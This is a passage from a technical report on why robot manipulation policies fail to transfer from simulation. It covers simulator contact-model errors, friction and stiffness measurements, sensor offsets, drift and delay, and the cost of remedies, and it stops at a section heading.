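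A policy trained at $\mu = 0.5$, with a small penalty on effort, might learn to squeeze with 10.8 newtons, 10% more than it needs to hold the object. Small losses of friction then have no visible effect, but every grasp fails once $\mu$ drops below 0.455. If friction falls by a fifth, to 0.4, the fingers can support only 8.6 of the object's 9.8 newtons of weight. The object then accelerates downward at 1.2 metres per second squared and slides about 15 centimetres in the first half second.

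Lifting an object with upward acceleration $a$ raises the required grip force to $m(g+a)/(2\mu)$, so the same 10% margin covers an acceleration of only about 1 metre per second squared.

Squeezing harder can also damage the object. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a robot with two five-fingered hands put 2-kilogram cardboard boxes on a shelf. The taped seam came apart on three of ten boxes with fixed finger commands, and on none of ten when each finger adjusted its own force around a threshold of 6 newtons. With ten boxes per condition, that difference could be chance, but the robot still has to grip a box firmly enough to hold it without crushing it.

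### What changes friction and stiffness in use

The friction coefficient $\mu$ depends on both surfaces and their condition. Dust keeps a rubber pad from touching the object and usually lowers friction. A film of water lubricates, although slight dampness can make some surfaces grip better. Warmth softens rubber, which can raise or lower friction. Wear polishes a textured pad or tears its surface. These effects are well known, but their size depends on the materials, so engineers have to measure them on their own robot.

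Figures from robot hands are scarce. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered hands, cites a durability test of a hand called ORCA. The silicone skin on two of its fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, or 6 to 11 hours of work at one grasp every ten seconds. A touch sensor on a fresh fingertip responded to forces as low as 0.05 newtons, while one on a degraded fingertip needed 6.38 newtons, almost two thirds of the grip force in the example above. These figures cover only skin damage and sensing, so the worn skin's loss of friction is still unknown.

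Soft fingertips also depart from Coulomb's law. In a simple model of a round rubber fingertip, friction is proportional to the contact area, which grows only as $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the normal force. Doubling the force then raises the friction limit by 59%, instead of the 100% that Coulomb's law predicts. If the rubber's friction at a given force drops by a fifth, the finger has to press 40% harder to compensate, compared with 25% under Coulomb's law.

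Stiffness matters most when the robot controls the position of its fingers instead of their force. If the pad acts as a spring of stiffness $k$ and a rigid finger stops a distance $x$ past first touch, the grip force is $kx$. If the pad softens to half its stiffness, the grip force falls from 10.8 newtons to 5.4, and the robot drops the object even though the coefficient of friction has not changed.

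### What simulators relax

At each time step, a physics engine (the part of a simulator that computes motion and forces) detects which shapes touch, computes the contact forces, and moves every body forward by a short interval $\Delta t$. Each of these stages introduces errors.

For the forces, Le Lidec and colleagues group the common engines by which of the three laws they keep:

| Contact model | Engines | Signorini | Coulomb | Maximum dissipation | Typical error |
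|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Bullet, ODE, DART, PhysX | kept | relaxed | relaxed | sliding objects veer sideways |
| Cone complementarity | MuJoCo, newer Drake | relaxed | kept | kept | sliding objects float above the surface |
| RaiSim's own model | RaiSim | kept | kept | relaxed | sliding objects lose too little energy |
| Nonlinear complementarity | Dojo | kept | kept | kept | slow, or fails to converge |

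In three dimensions, the forces that Coulomb's law allows form a cone. The linear models' error comes from replacing this cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided, whose flat faces simplify the equations. If each face lies at distance $\mu N$ from the axis, friction along a diagonal can reach $\sqrt{2}\,\mu N$, which is 41% too much. In the grip example, with the weight along that diagonal, the simulated object would not slide until $\mu$ fell to 0.32, while the real one starts to slide at 0.455.

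Cone models keep the round friction cone but let a sliding contact carry force across a gap of about $\Delta t\,\mu\,|v_t|$. For a cup sliding at $|v_t| = 0.5$ metres per second, with a friction coefficient of $\mu = 0.5$ and a time step of $\Delta t = 2$ milliseconds, the gap is half a millimetre. The gap closes when the cup stops, and a smaller time step shrinks it.

Many engines also make contacts soft, letting bodies overlap and pushing them apart with a force proportional to the depth. In the simplest version, the resting overlap is $N/k$, where $N$ is the contact force and $k$ is the stiffness chosen for the simulation. At a grip force of 9.8 newtons, a stiffness of 10,800 newtons per metre gives an overlap of 0.9 millimetres. A tenth of that stiffness gives 9 millimetres, which puts the fingertip through the wall of a thin cup.

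Stiffness could in principle come from measurements of the real material, but Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) report in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* that roboticists often choose it to make the simulation run fast. Le Lidec and colleagues criticise MuJoCo for setting its softness as a small fraction of a matrix in the equations, which makes them easier to solve but has no physical justification. Abuelsamen notes that, with MuJoCo's method, an object resting under gravity sinks to a depth that doesn't depend on its mass, so a full crate overlaps the floor no more than an empty one. MuJoCo's softness also acts along the surface, so dry friction disappears and a contact that should stick can move slightly.

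The time step also adds overlap. In engines that prevent overlap by correcting velocities, a body still approaching another at speed $v$ after the correction moves a further $v\,\Delta t$ into it in one step. The simulated Shadow Hand in Isaac Gym used a physics step of 1/120 of a second, so a finger still closing at 10 centimetres per second could travel 0.8 millimetres too far in one step. Abuelsamen describes an older test in which researchers looked for the largest time step at which a simulated hand could still hold a capsule. That step differed by a factor of 500 across four engines. MuJoCo worked with the longest steps, but its developers ran the test and left open whether better tuning would have helped the other engines.

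Physics engines often stop computing contact forces before they are exact. A popular method, projected Gauss-Seidel, corrects one contact at a time and repeats until it reaches an iteration limit. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000-kilogram cube stacked on a one-gram cube. Methods that treat contacts one at a time had not converged after 10,000 iterations, while methods that treat all contacts together handled the stack. A robot hand holding a light object is a milder case of the same mass imbalance.

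One-at-a-time methods also produced internal forces that stretched a resting cube. The cube doesn't move, so its trajectory looks right, but a simulated touch sensor would register forces that a real one would not. Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that the simulator Isaac Lab gave unreliable sideways forces for the shape of their robot's fingertips. They discarded that component, which supports the object's weight in a two-finger grasp, and trained their touch policies on the perpendicular force alone.

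Simulators also simplify shapes. Collision code works fastest on convex shapes, so engineers often represent an object by its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses it. The hull of a cup is solid, so no simulated finger can reach inside to hold the rim. Splitting the cup into several convex pieces avoids this but requires more computation.

### Solvers compared with exact solutions

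Le Lidec and colleagues implemented the main contact solvers in a single C++ library so that differences between results would come from the contact method rather than the rest of the simulator. When they let a cube slide to a stop, the cone model made it bounce slightly, and the cube's energy clearly differed from the exact formula. RaiSim's model came closer, but only solving the full nonlinear problem matched the formula.

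The next experiment tested whether this matters for a robot by running a controller on a simulated four-legged robot, Solo-12, with each contact method in turn. On flat ground with good grip ($\mu = 0.9$), the robot's speed hardly differed between methods, because the feet mostly stuck. On slippery ground ($\mu = 0.3$) with bumps of about 10 centimetres, the feet slid, and the speeds under the cone model and RaiSim's model soon differed from those under the full laws. Testing only on flat ground with good grip would therefore have missed these differences.

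The comparison used exact formulas and simulations with much smaller time steps as references, not a physical robot or cube. The errors therefore measure departures from the three laws, which are themselves an approximation. Only experiments with real objects can show how good that approximation is.

### Measurements on real objects

In 2016, Yu, Rodriguez and Bauza Villalonga at MIT produced a large dataset by using an industrial robot to push objects across flat surfaces while recording positions and forces. *Latest Datasets and Technologies Presented in the Workshop on Grasping and Manipulation* (2016) describes how they varied the surface material, the object's shape, the point of contact, and the direction, speed and acceleration of the push. Under Coulomb's law, friction does not depend on speed or direction, so a set-up like this can test the law as well as supply a value for $\mu$.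 A follow-up, *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (2018), examines direction-dependent friction and bias from the way the data were collected. Both make it harder to summarise a surface in one number. Wood, for instance, can be smoother along the grain than across it, and repeated pushes can polish the patch under test.

Acosta and colleagues compared three physics engines with real impacts. Their first data set contains 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre, 0.37-kilogram acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the recorded tosses. Each simulated toss started from the measured position and velocity of the real cube. They also measured the coefficient of friction separately, by tilting the surface until the cube slid, and got 0.18.

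| Engine | Best-fitting friction (measured: 0.18) | Mean position error | Mean rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 1.4 cm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 2.5 cm | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 1.5 cm | 16.5° |

The overall path of a tumbling cube simulated in Drake, Bullet and MuJoCo agreed well with that of the real cube, but the rotation errors varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 20 degrees. In Drake and Bullet, the simulated cube bounced less than the real one, so it sometimes slid where the real cube bounced, and came to rest on a different face. MuJoCo's impacts were softer and longer, with deeper overlap, and no single setting fixed this across all tosses. All three engines reproduced certain tosses poorly, often ones in which an edge or corner struck the table with friction.

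The friction column matters more for robot learning. Each engine fits the same tosses best with a different coefficient, and none of the three matches the measured one. Bullet's is twice the real value and Drake's is little more than half. The fitted friction apparently compensates for other errors in the contact model, so it may not suit another task. System identification on one kind of motion can thus make the simulated motion more accurate but the parameter less accurate. If an engineer reused these coefficients to grip a 1-kilogram acrylic object between wooden fingers, the robot could drop or damage it. Each finger needs to press with 27 newtons at the measured friction. Bullet's value would give 14 newtons, too little to hold the object, and Drake's would give 49, enough to crush something fragile.

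The second data set covers 22 jump landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues replayed the measured motor torques in Drake and MuJoCo and compared the simulated and real motion over 50 milliseconds around each impact. They left out Bullet because it could not represent the inertia of the motors and gears. Both engines closely reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis, including how fast it changed during the impact. But when the robot landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated body twisted more than the real one. A likely reason is that a real foot touches the ground over a patch, which resists twisting, while both engines modeled contact at single points.

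Many combinations of stiffness and damping fitted the landings about equally well, and the authors conclude that engineers needn't identify contact parameters in great detail. That is reasonable for the overall motion of a landing, but the landings give almost no information about friction because the feet never slipped. In the cube tosses, where sliding was common, the error depended strongly on the friction value.

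Acosta and colleagues tried Isaac Gym and found its accuracy on their data "quite poor". They left it out of the comparison because users could not adjust its contact softness at the time. Isaac Gym later became the most used simulator for robot hands, appearing in 35 of the papers in Abuelsamen's survey.

In October 2026, Cha and colleagues published one of the few direct comparisons of simulated and physical contact force. A robot's left index finger tapped three times on a flat surface that held a force sensor. A simulated copy in MuJoCo received the same commands and had the same starting position, controller settings and effort limit. The two force curves differed in shape, with a root-mean-square error of 5.3 newtons, which is more than half the force each finger needs in the grip example at $\mu = 0.5$.

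The test covers one finger and one sequence of taps. Cha and colleagues name the contact model, flexing in the hardware and the response of the motors as possible sources of the error. A tap of the right strength would also raise the error if it arrived slightly late. Because of this error, the researchers trained their force estimator on real measurements instead of simulated ones. The estimator's average error was 0.25 newtons over ten fingers, but the test samples came from the same continuous recordings as the training samples, which makes the task easier.

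*ContactBench 1.0*, also from October 2026, approaches the problem from the object's side. (It has no connection with the code library of Le Lidec and colleagues, which happens to be called ContactBench too.) Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContactBench 1.0*, designed more than 40 objects, such as door handles, outlets and locks, that any laboratory can 3D-print, each with a simulated twin. Built-in plastic springs set how hard the robot has to push. To check the forces, a robot with a force sensor at its wrist pressed or plugged each tested object ten times:

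| Object | Peak force, real products | Peak force, printed copies | Largest difference between two printers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door handles | 5.5–9.5 N | 5.0–9.5 N | 0.5 N |
| Power outlets | 5.2–37.2 N | 8.0–29.3 N | 1.2 N |

One of the two real outlets needed about seven times the force of the other, and a camera image would give a robot little indication of which one it faces.

Xiang and colleagues simulated the door handle with an idealised spring in place of the printed one and adjusted its stiffness and starting torque. The simulated force curves then had the same shape and order as those of three printed handles. Because they tuned the spring to these curves, the match shows only that the model can fit the measurements. Testing its predictions would require a handle that wasn't used in the tuning. The curves reflect the resistance inside the handle, so they don't test friction between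 finger and handle. The policies in the paper learned from human demonstrations, not in the simulator, so their results aren't evidence about transfer from simulation.

### What papers leave out about their engines

Measurements like those above are rare. Abuelsamen reviewed the published descriptions of 15 engines and found only two that report an overlap depth, both in papers about contact accuracy. None of the 15 descriptions gives a default time step. The available figures can't be compared because one is a theoretical bound for a point mass at rest, another comes from a humanoid dropped on the floor, and a third comes from small blocks falling under their own weight. No paper in the survey gives the overlap for a fingertip holding an object.

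This gap can distort results. *D-Grasp*, one of the surveyed papers, notes that a hand that starts deep inside an object may score better, because the two shapes become entangled and the object can't fall. A high simulated success rate may then reflect a physically impossible grasp. The missing measurement, overlap depth, is not hard to make. NVIDIA's collection of training tasks for Isaac Gym already includes code that computes it for assembly tasks.

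Abuelsamen argues that a simulator's name is no longer even a rough guide to its physics. Newton, a recent engine, offers several contact solvers. Isaac Lab can run on PhysX or, through Newton, on a version of MuJoCo, and the two make different contact errors. Two papers that name Isaac Lab may therefore have used different contact laws. Abuelsamen asks authors to report the solver as well as the simulator.

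Acosta and colleagues got their favourable cube result by testing Drake with a nonlinear spring-and-damper contact model. Le Lidec and colleagues studied the convex method that Drake's developers published a year later, so the cube result doesn't automatically carry over to it.

Simulation settings can change how many grasps hold. One group reported that 54% of the grasps from its two-handed method held in Isaac Gym. Another group ran the same grasps in MuJoCo with a lower friction coefficient, and only half as many held, with more than a centimetre of overlap. Because both the engine and the friction changed, these results don't show how much each contributed.

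### From a contact error to a failed policy

These measurements can show that a contact model is wrong, by how much, and in which kind of motion, but not that the error caused a policy to fail. A policy can succeed despite a wrong model, as the Khepera controllers did in the T-shaped maze, and it can fail for a reason unrelated to contact, such as a slow motor or a misplaced camera.

Papers on robot hands often don't compare simulated contact with physical contact. Abuelsamen complains that most of their discussion of the reality gap is "attribution without measurement". The paper on PenSpin, a policy that twirls a pen, explains the shortfall by a physics gap that randomization can't close, but includes no experiment that isolates physics. MuJoCo Playground attributes the gap to the flex of a low-cost hand without measuring that flex. The paper on DeXtreme, a policy that turns a cube in the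 hand, lists four possible causes, including a thumb that was faulty in most of the trials, but no experiment separates them.

DeXtreme also shows how a perception error can look like a contact error. When its developers replayed recorded real movements in the simulator, the cube overlapped the fingers from the start because the recorded cube positions, which came from a camera-based estimator, were wrong. According to Abuelsamen, readers commonly attribute the overlap to the contact model. Where researchers have identified the cause of a sim-to-real failure, it has more often been perception or the motors than contact.

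Abuelsamen linked measured model error to success on a real robot. The researchers fitted their simulator several times, ranked the fits by dynamics-model error, and trained a policy on each. The policy from the best fit grasped the object in 8 of 10 attempts, and the one from the worst fit in none. This is strong evidence that model error matters, but the ranking doesn't separate contact from the rest of the dynamics. To isolate the effect of contact, an experimenter would have to run the same policy on the same robot and change only the contact, for example by fitting fingertip pads with known, lower friction.

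## Experiments with drifting and miscalibrated sensors

Sensor errors are easier to test in isolation than contact errors, because an experimenter can add a known error to the readings and leave the robot, the objects and the policy unchanged. Researchers have done this for joint angles, object positions, camera poses and delays, mostly in simulation and sometimes on real robots. The errors they add usually stay constant for a whole rollout, so they are simpler than the errors of an ageing sensor.

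Averaging reduces jitter but not offset, so the offset soon makes up most of the total error. If a camera system locates a cup with 5 millimetres of jitter and a 5-millimetre offset, averaging 25 readings cuts the jitter to 1 millimetre, but the combined root-mean-square error falls only from 7.1 to 5.1 millimetres. Over a few seconds, drift looks just like an offset. An engineer can measure an offset once and subtract it, but a correction for drift goes out of date.

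### Inertial sensors and odometry

With some sensors, a constant error in the readings causes drift in what the robot computes from them. A gyroscope measures how fast the robot is turning, and the robot adds up the readings to get an angle. If the rate is wrong by 0.02° per second, the angle is wrong by 1.2° after one minute and 12° after ten. Errors grow faster when the robot computes position from an accelerometer, because it adds up acceleration to get velocity and then adds up velocity to get position. If its tilt estimate is off by 1°, the robot counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration, and after 10 seconds its computed position is off by 8.6 metres.

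Walking robots combine inertial readings with leg movements or camera images to produce *odometry*, a running estimate of how far the robot has moved from its starting point. This estimate still drifts because it isn't checked against a fixed landmark.

*Evaluating Accuracy of Vine Robot Shape Sensing with Distributed Inertial Measurement Units* (Laudenslager, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2026) reports measurements of sensor drift on a soft, inflatable robot that grows from its tip. Across 15 sensors, the orientation error grew by an average of 1.33° per minute. Some sensors drifted far more than others, and elapsed time accounted for only 16% of the variation in the error. Subtracting the average drift would therefore do little to correct any particular sensor. The researchers instead re-zeroed the sensors before each trial, which kept the expected drift below about 2°.

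Drift can corrupt a legged robot's map of the ground. *Neural Scene Representation for Locomotion on Structured Terrain* (Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues, 2022) reports that while the four-legged ANYmal climbed stairs, its estimate of its own height suddenly sank by 7 centimetres. A standard mapping method then combined old and new measurements at different heights, which left the map uneven.

They also simulated the effects of drift by adding false bumps to the robots' terrain maps and giving them 7 seconds to cross difficult ground. With 20-centimetre bumps, about 70% of the robots stayed on their feet but fewer than 20% arrived on time, so counting only falls would have missed most of the failures. The bumps imitate the map errors that drift causes, but not how those errors grow over time. To correct the map, the researchers used a network that realigns it with the latest measurements, which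 keeps it accurate relative to the robot even if both have drifted relative to the room.

### Joint encoders

An encoder measures a joint's angle from a zero that somebody has to set. If the shoulder's zero is off by 1°, the hand is off by about 12 millimetres at a reach of 0.7 metres. *Screw Attention* (2026), which builds the arm's geometry into a policy network, cites average hand-position errors of 3.3 to 8.8 millimetres for the factory model of Franka arms. These errors correspond to joint offsets of about 0.2 to 0.4°.

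The experimenters added a random offset to each simulated joint reading and kept it fixed for the whole rollout. With offsets of 0.25° and 0.5°, which are typical of a factory-calibrated arm, the policy's success rate fell by less than 2 percentage points, while that of a conventional controller with the same readings fell by up to 6. Larger offsets sharply reduced both success rates.

The same kind of error can take a walking robot off course without making it fall. In *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a simulated humanoid with joint offsets of 3° stayed upright in every trial, but its footsteps landed about 1.19 metres from where they should have. Estimating and correcting the offsets reduced the deviation to 27 millimetres.

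### Cameras and robot bases

A policy trained with one fixed camera learns how positions in the image relate to positions the arm can reach. If somebody bumps the camera, that relation changes. In *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate that turning the camera by 5° moves the target by 21 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide. They also cite a simulated benchmark in which changed camera positions cut the success rate of one widely used *vision-language-action model* from 94% to 16%. These models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

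Moving the robot's base by 5 centimetres has the same effect on the arm's aim, but hardly changes the view from a fixed camera. A simulator can also hide this fault. The LIBERO benchmark gives the hand's position relative to the room instead of the robot's base, so a displaced robot still gets the correct target. A real robot doesn't have this information. Li and colleagues had to change the coordinate system before they could test the problem.

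One method uses the arm itself as a calibration target. The joint angles determine where the arm is relative to its base, and a depth camera measures where it is relative to the camera. A moved camera and a moved base can produce the same picture of the arm but require different actions, so the method distinguishes them by comparing the background with an earlier photograph of the empty table. On four tasks with a real UR5e arm, the method raised success under shifted conditions by 36.7 percentage points, which is 87% of the gain expected from knowing the shift exactly.

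Another approach gives the policy the camera's measured position as an input. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025), this improved both types of policy on all three real-robot tasks, with 21 rollouts per setting. This approach requires a new measurement whenever the camera moves.

An error in the measured camera position is a different fault from a moved camera. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports a test in which the cameras stayed in place but the policy received wrong positions and angles for them, with typical errors of 20 millimetres and 2° on each axis. The success rate fell only from 52.56% to 52.13%. The images were still correct, so the result gives little evidence about what happens when a camera is bumped.

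A policy can also learn to work with a constantly moving camera. The policy in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) succeeded in 43% of simulated and real rollouts with a moving camera, which a person held in the real rollouts. This was 15.6% worse than with stationary cameras.

### Force and touch sensors

A force sensor at the wrist carries the weight of the gripper, so its reading changes as the hand turns, even when the robot touches nothing. In *ManipForce* (2025), this error reached 8 newtons in either direction, close to the 9.8 newtons that each finger needed in the earlier grip example. Subtracting the calculated weight reduced the error to within 1 newton. The sensor's zero point can also drift. *Real-Time Non-Contact Force Compensation for Wrist-Mounted Force/Torque Sensors* (2026) reports that the developers of a surgical training system had to recalibrate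 often, sometimes before every run.

Touch sensors also wear out, because they sit in or under the skin that makes contact. The worn ORCA fingertips in the previous section needed more than a hundred times as much force to respond as fresh ones. Endurance tests in *OpenTac* (2026), *KineSoft* (2025), *TacCap* (2025) and *MagicGripper* (2025) show how differently other touch and strain sensors age:

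| Source | Use before or during the test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenTac* | 10 hours of pressing on one spot | readings rose gradually after two hours, then settled |
| *KineSoft* | 1,000 bending cycles over 14 hours | up to 8.3% in one sensor, gone after a rest |
| *TacCap* | 1,760 contacts | 3.74% on average, against 14% after 100 contacts for the DIGIT sensor |
| *MagicGripper* | about 40,000 contacts | accuracy fell slowly up to 32,000 contacts, then faster |

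These changes need different corrections. If only the sensor's zero point has shifted, the robot can subtract the reading it gets when it touches nothing. A sensor that has become less sensitive will still read too low on every contact after that subtraction. Leaving the sensor unloaded helps temporarily deformed material recover, but it doesn't repair a worn surface.

The tests in the table measured how the sensors performed, which can be only loosely related to the success of a policy that uses them. In *TacO*, Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026) pressed several touch sensors 60 times over an hour. The readings of a liquid-metal sensor varied about 60 times as much from press to press as those of a force-sensing resistor. They then trained policies with and without touch readings to move a can of unknown weight. Adding readings from the liquid-metal sensor raised success from 10 to 15 out of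 20, while adding readings from the resistor left it at 10. The samples are small, but steady readings were evidently not enough to make the resistor useful.

### Delay

Even when a sensor is accurate, a delayed reading gives a robot hand's earlier position, so the error is the hand's speed times the delay. At 0.2 metres per second, a delay of 20 milliseconds causes an error of 4 millimetres, and a delay of 250 milliseconds causes one of 50 millimetres. The error disappears when the hand stops, so a calibration check at rest won't reveal it.

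Simulators often leave delay out by accident. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many of them advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action, whereas the real world keeps changing while the policy computes. The textbook recommends measuring the time from sensor reading to motor response on the robot and reproducing it in simulation. The experiments in *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) similarly let a simulated robot continue with its previous plan while the policy worked on the next one.

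*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a drone trained to change shape as it lands. Its policy did not transfer from simulation until the simulation included a 20-millisecond observation delay and the motors' response. The paper reports the two changes together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

Policies that plan several actions at once can also make a robot repeat movements it has just made. *Homeward* (2026) points out that this happens when a plan starts from a position the robot has already left. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a small, fast network used current observations to correct the actions of a large policy that planned with a delay of four steps. The combination succeeded in 96.2% of simulated rollouts, compared with 81.4% for a different learning method with no delay.

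### Why a policy follows a constant offset

Engineers often add jitter to a policy's readings during training to make it less sensitive to sensor error. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) tested whether this also protects against a constant offset. The policies learned two simulated tasks, placing a can and fitting a nut onto a peg, from 200 human demonstrations each. Malili added jitter to the object's recorded position.

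People steer the robot's hand towards the object, so the position of the hand is a second clue to where the object is. Malili calls it the *proprioceptive anchor*, after proprioception, the sense of one's own body position. A policy that weights both clues by their reliability responds to a change in the object reading with the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the jitter and $V$ is the variance of the anchor's error. On the nut task, Malili's diffusion policies behaved as if the anchor's error were about 6.5 millimetres. With 12 millimetres of jitter, $\alpha$ is then $42/(42+144)$, or 0.23. A reading that is wrong by 10 millimetres changes the action only as much as a 2.3-millimetre error would change that of a policy trained without jitter. After one calibration for each policy, the formula predicted the weight in ten new cases with an average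 error of 0.025.

Malili measured these weights on states from the human demonstrations. During a rollout, the protection fails because the policy itself moves the hand. Suppose every reading places the can 10 millimetres too far to the left. The policy steers left, and the hand's position then agrees with the false reading. Until the gripper touches something, the policy receives the same inputs as it would from a perfect sensor with the can actually 10 millimetres further left, so it has to react in the same way. A policy that is better at following a displaced object will therefore also follow a false reading more closely.

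To test this, Malili shifted the readings by 10 millimetres in either direction for 24 policies trained with jitter. In all 24, the hand's aim moved further than expected from $\alpha$ alone. Of the 15 policies that were competent enough and had a low enough $\alpha$ to give a clear result, eight followed the offset fully and seven partly. Malili had predicted that all of them would follow it fully, and therefore reports the outcome as mixed.

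A further experiment explains some of the partial cases. Malili moved the real object by 10 millimetres and left the readings correct, using only policies with the simpler of the two network types. Their aim shifted almost exactly as much as it had with false readings. Three of these policies had followed the false offset only partly, and they also followed the real object only 60 to 81% of the way. This suggests that they responded weakly to any change in the reported position, rather than being protected against false readings. Malili did not run this check on the diffusion policies, so some of those may have had partial protection.

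Training with jitter also lowered success when the readings were perfect. On the can task, the diffusion policies succeeded 100% of the time without added jitter in training, but 88%, 65% and 22% of the time with 6, 12 and 24 millimetres.

All of these results come from simulation with artificial noise, and the policies received object coordinates, not camera images. The argument about offsets applies more broadly, to any policy that would receive the same inputs before contact whether the reading was wrong or the object had moved. Such a policy needs other information to detect the error, such as a touch reading or a second camera with its own calibration.

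### Wrong joint zeros in training and in use

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) examines the effect of mismatched joint zeros on a real two-armed robot. The researchers fine-tuned the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$ to take a test tube from a rack, hand it from the left arm to the right, and insert it into another rack. All 30 trials failed when the robot running the policy had different joint zeros from the robot that had supplied the demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the true success rate under this mismatch is at most about 10%.

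Next, they tested wrong zeros in the training data. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations, some with fixed offsets added to the 14 recorded joint angles, and then ran 30 trials on a correctly calibrated robot. The success rates are for the precise part of the task:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| 100 correct demonstrations | 63.3% |
| 25 correct, 75 with offsets biased in one direction | 66.7% |
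| none correct, offsets biased in one direction | 26.7% |
| none correct, offsets that average to zero | 20.0% |

The first two results are statistically indistinguishable, so a large share of miscalibrated data did no visible harm here. Replacing the 25 correct demonstrations with miscalibrated ones lowered performance by 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 59.

In the last row, the offsets cancelled across the data set but not within any single demonstration. If half the demonstrations record a true angle of 30° as 34° and the other half record it as 26°, the average is right, but no demonstration pairs the scene with the reading a correctly calibrated robot would give. Averaging helps with repeated readings of the same quantity, but it doesn't correct the errors in individual examples.

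The policies in these experiments used *relative actions*, which specify how far to move from the current angle. If $b$ is a joint's offset, it cancels in the difference between two readings:

$$(q_{t+1}+b)-(q_t+b)=q_{t+1}-q_t$$

When a robot joint moves from 30° to 35°, a sensor with a 4° offset records the motion as 34° to 39°, but the relative action is 5° with or without the offset. The absolute targets would be 35° without the offset and 39° with it, which conflict if the policy relies mainly on the camera image. However, the policy still receives the offset in its joint reading, so relative actions were not enough to prevent the 30 failures.

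The researchers suggest that the policy trained on mixed data learned to rely more on its cameras than on exact joint angles, but they did not test that explanation directly. They also used only one model and one action format, introduced the offsets artificially, and based some of their results on a single training run.

### A humanoid trained with persistent position errors

In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) taught a Unitree G1 humanoid a 43-second Japanese festival dance. An early policy drifted sideways because it tried to correct position errors that existed only in the robot's estimate. Shehata then continued training with a random position error of up to 15 centimetres in each simulated rollout, along with errors in orientation and speed. The paper calls these errors "drift", but each stayed constant during its ten-second rollout, so they are offsets in this report's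 terms.

The simulated reward fell from 40.3 to 35.4, and the simulated robot's distance from its intended position rose to more than half a metre. But the change appeared to help on hardware. The earlier policy had completed the dance twice, but only on a foam mat and with a person steadying the robot. The new one danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without support and then fell during a passage on one leg.

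Shehata scored each policy under its own training conditions, and the new policy's conditions were harder, so its lower reward does not mean that it was worse. A fair comparison in simulation would run both policies with and without the persistent error.

The hardware comparison is weak too. Shehata did not match the floor, the operator or the session, and we can confirm only two trials of the earlier policy and one of the later from the log. Foam puts the earlier policy at a particular disadvantage, because the robot tended to fall on foam with every version of the dance. The later policy had also trained for 10,000 more iterations. Shehata began checking the files loaded onto the robot for corrupted motor settings only with the later version, so a corrupted file may have contributed to the robot's instability under the earlier policy. The result justifies a controlled test of training with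 persistent errors, but doesn't measure the benefit of that training.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random offsets in training, fixed for each rollout | dependence on one exact calibration | can reduce performance with accurate sensors; requires a realistic range of errors |
| Less reliance on absolute position | wandering odometry | the robot itself wanders |
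| Relative actions | joint offsets in recorded actions | the offset remains in the observations |
| Recalibration | offsets, and drift up to that moment | downtime and a trustworthy reference, again and again |
| Fault detection | errors that training did not cover | extra time and a source of information without the same fault |

Engineers need measurements from their own robot to choose the offsets for training. *ECO* (2026), which presents a training method for walking humanoids, reports both fast noise and slow errors in the robot's sensors, including an orientation estimate that shifted after a reset. Training included random errors of the measured size, and the paper reports successful transfer but no comparison that isolates the effect of adding them. Such training can teach a policy to leave more clearance around an object but, by Malili's argument, not to detect an offset that none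 of its inputs contradicts.

A dancing robot can rely less on absolute position because it can end up half a metre from its mark and still perform well. An arm that has to put a cup on a particular shelf can't do without that information unless a camera or touch sensor replaces it.

Recalibration tackles the error itself, but it can go wrong. On Shehata's robots, calibration with the manufacturer's help reduced a sideways tilt error from 0.47° to 0.08°. When another robot kept veering off course, the main suspect was joint zeros that someone had edited by hand. For touch sensors, replacement may be simpler, though someone still has to notice the wear in time. *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a fingertip that becomes damaged gradually and has its sensing part in a replaceable cartridge. The survey *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics*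 (2026) warns that worn coatings and clouded optics can invalidate a calibration without any visible failure, and recommends sensors that monitor themselves.

Fault detection has produced large gains in simulation. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added an unknown constant offset to a simulated arm's motion commands, which cut the success rate to 9%. They had a general-purpose AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare the commanded movements with the actual ones and describe the error to a policy trained to use such feedback, which raised the success rate to 87%. Successful rollouts took a median of 55 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the policy alone, mostly because the robot waited about 8 seconds for each answer from the AI model.

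This check might miss a wrong joint zero on a real arm. If the same faulty encoders measure the arm's "actual" movement, the offset cancels, as in the formula for relative actions, and the commanded and measured movements agree. A camera could reveal the mismatch. Li and colleagues use a physical constraint for a similar purpose. The robot's base can't leave the floor, so if their method estimates that the base has risen or sunk by more than 2 centimetres or tipped by more than 2°, one of the measurements must be wrong. The robot then runs without any correction, because the check doesn't show which measurement failed.

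### Drift over weeks and months

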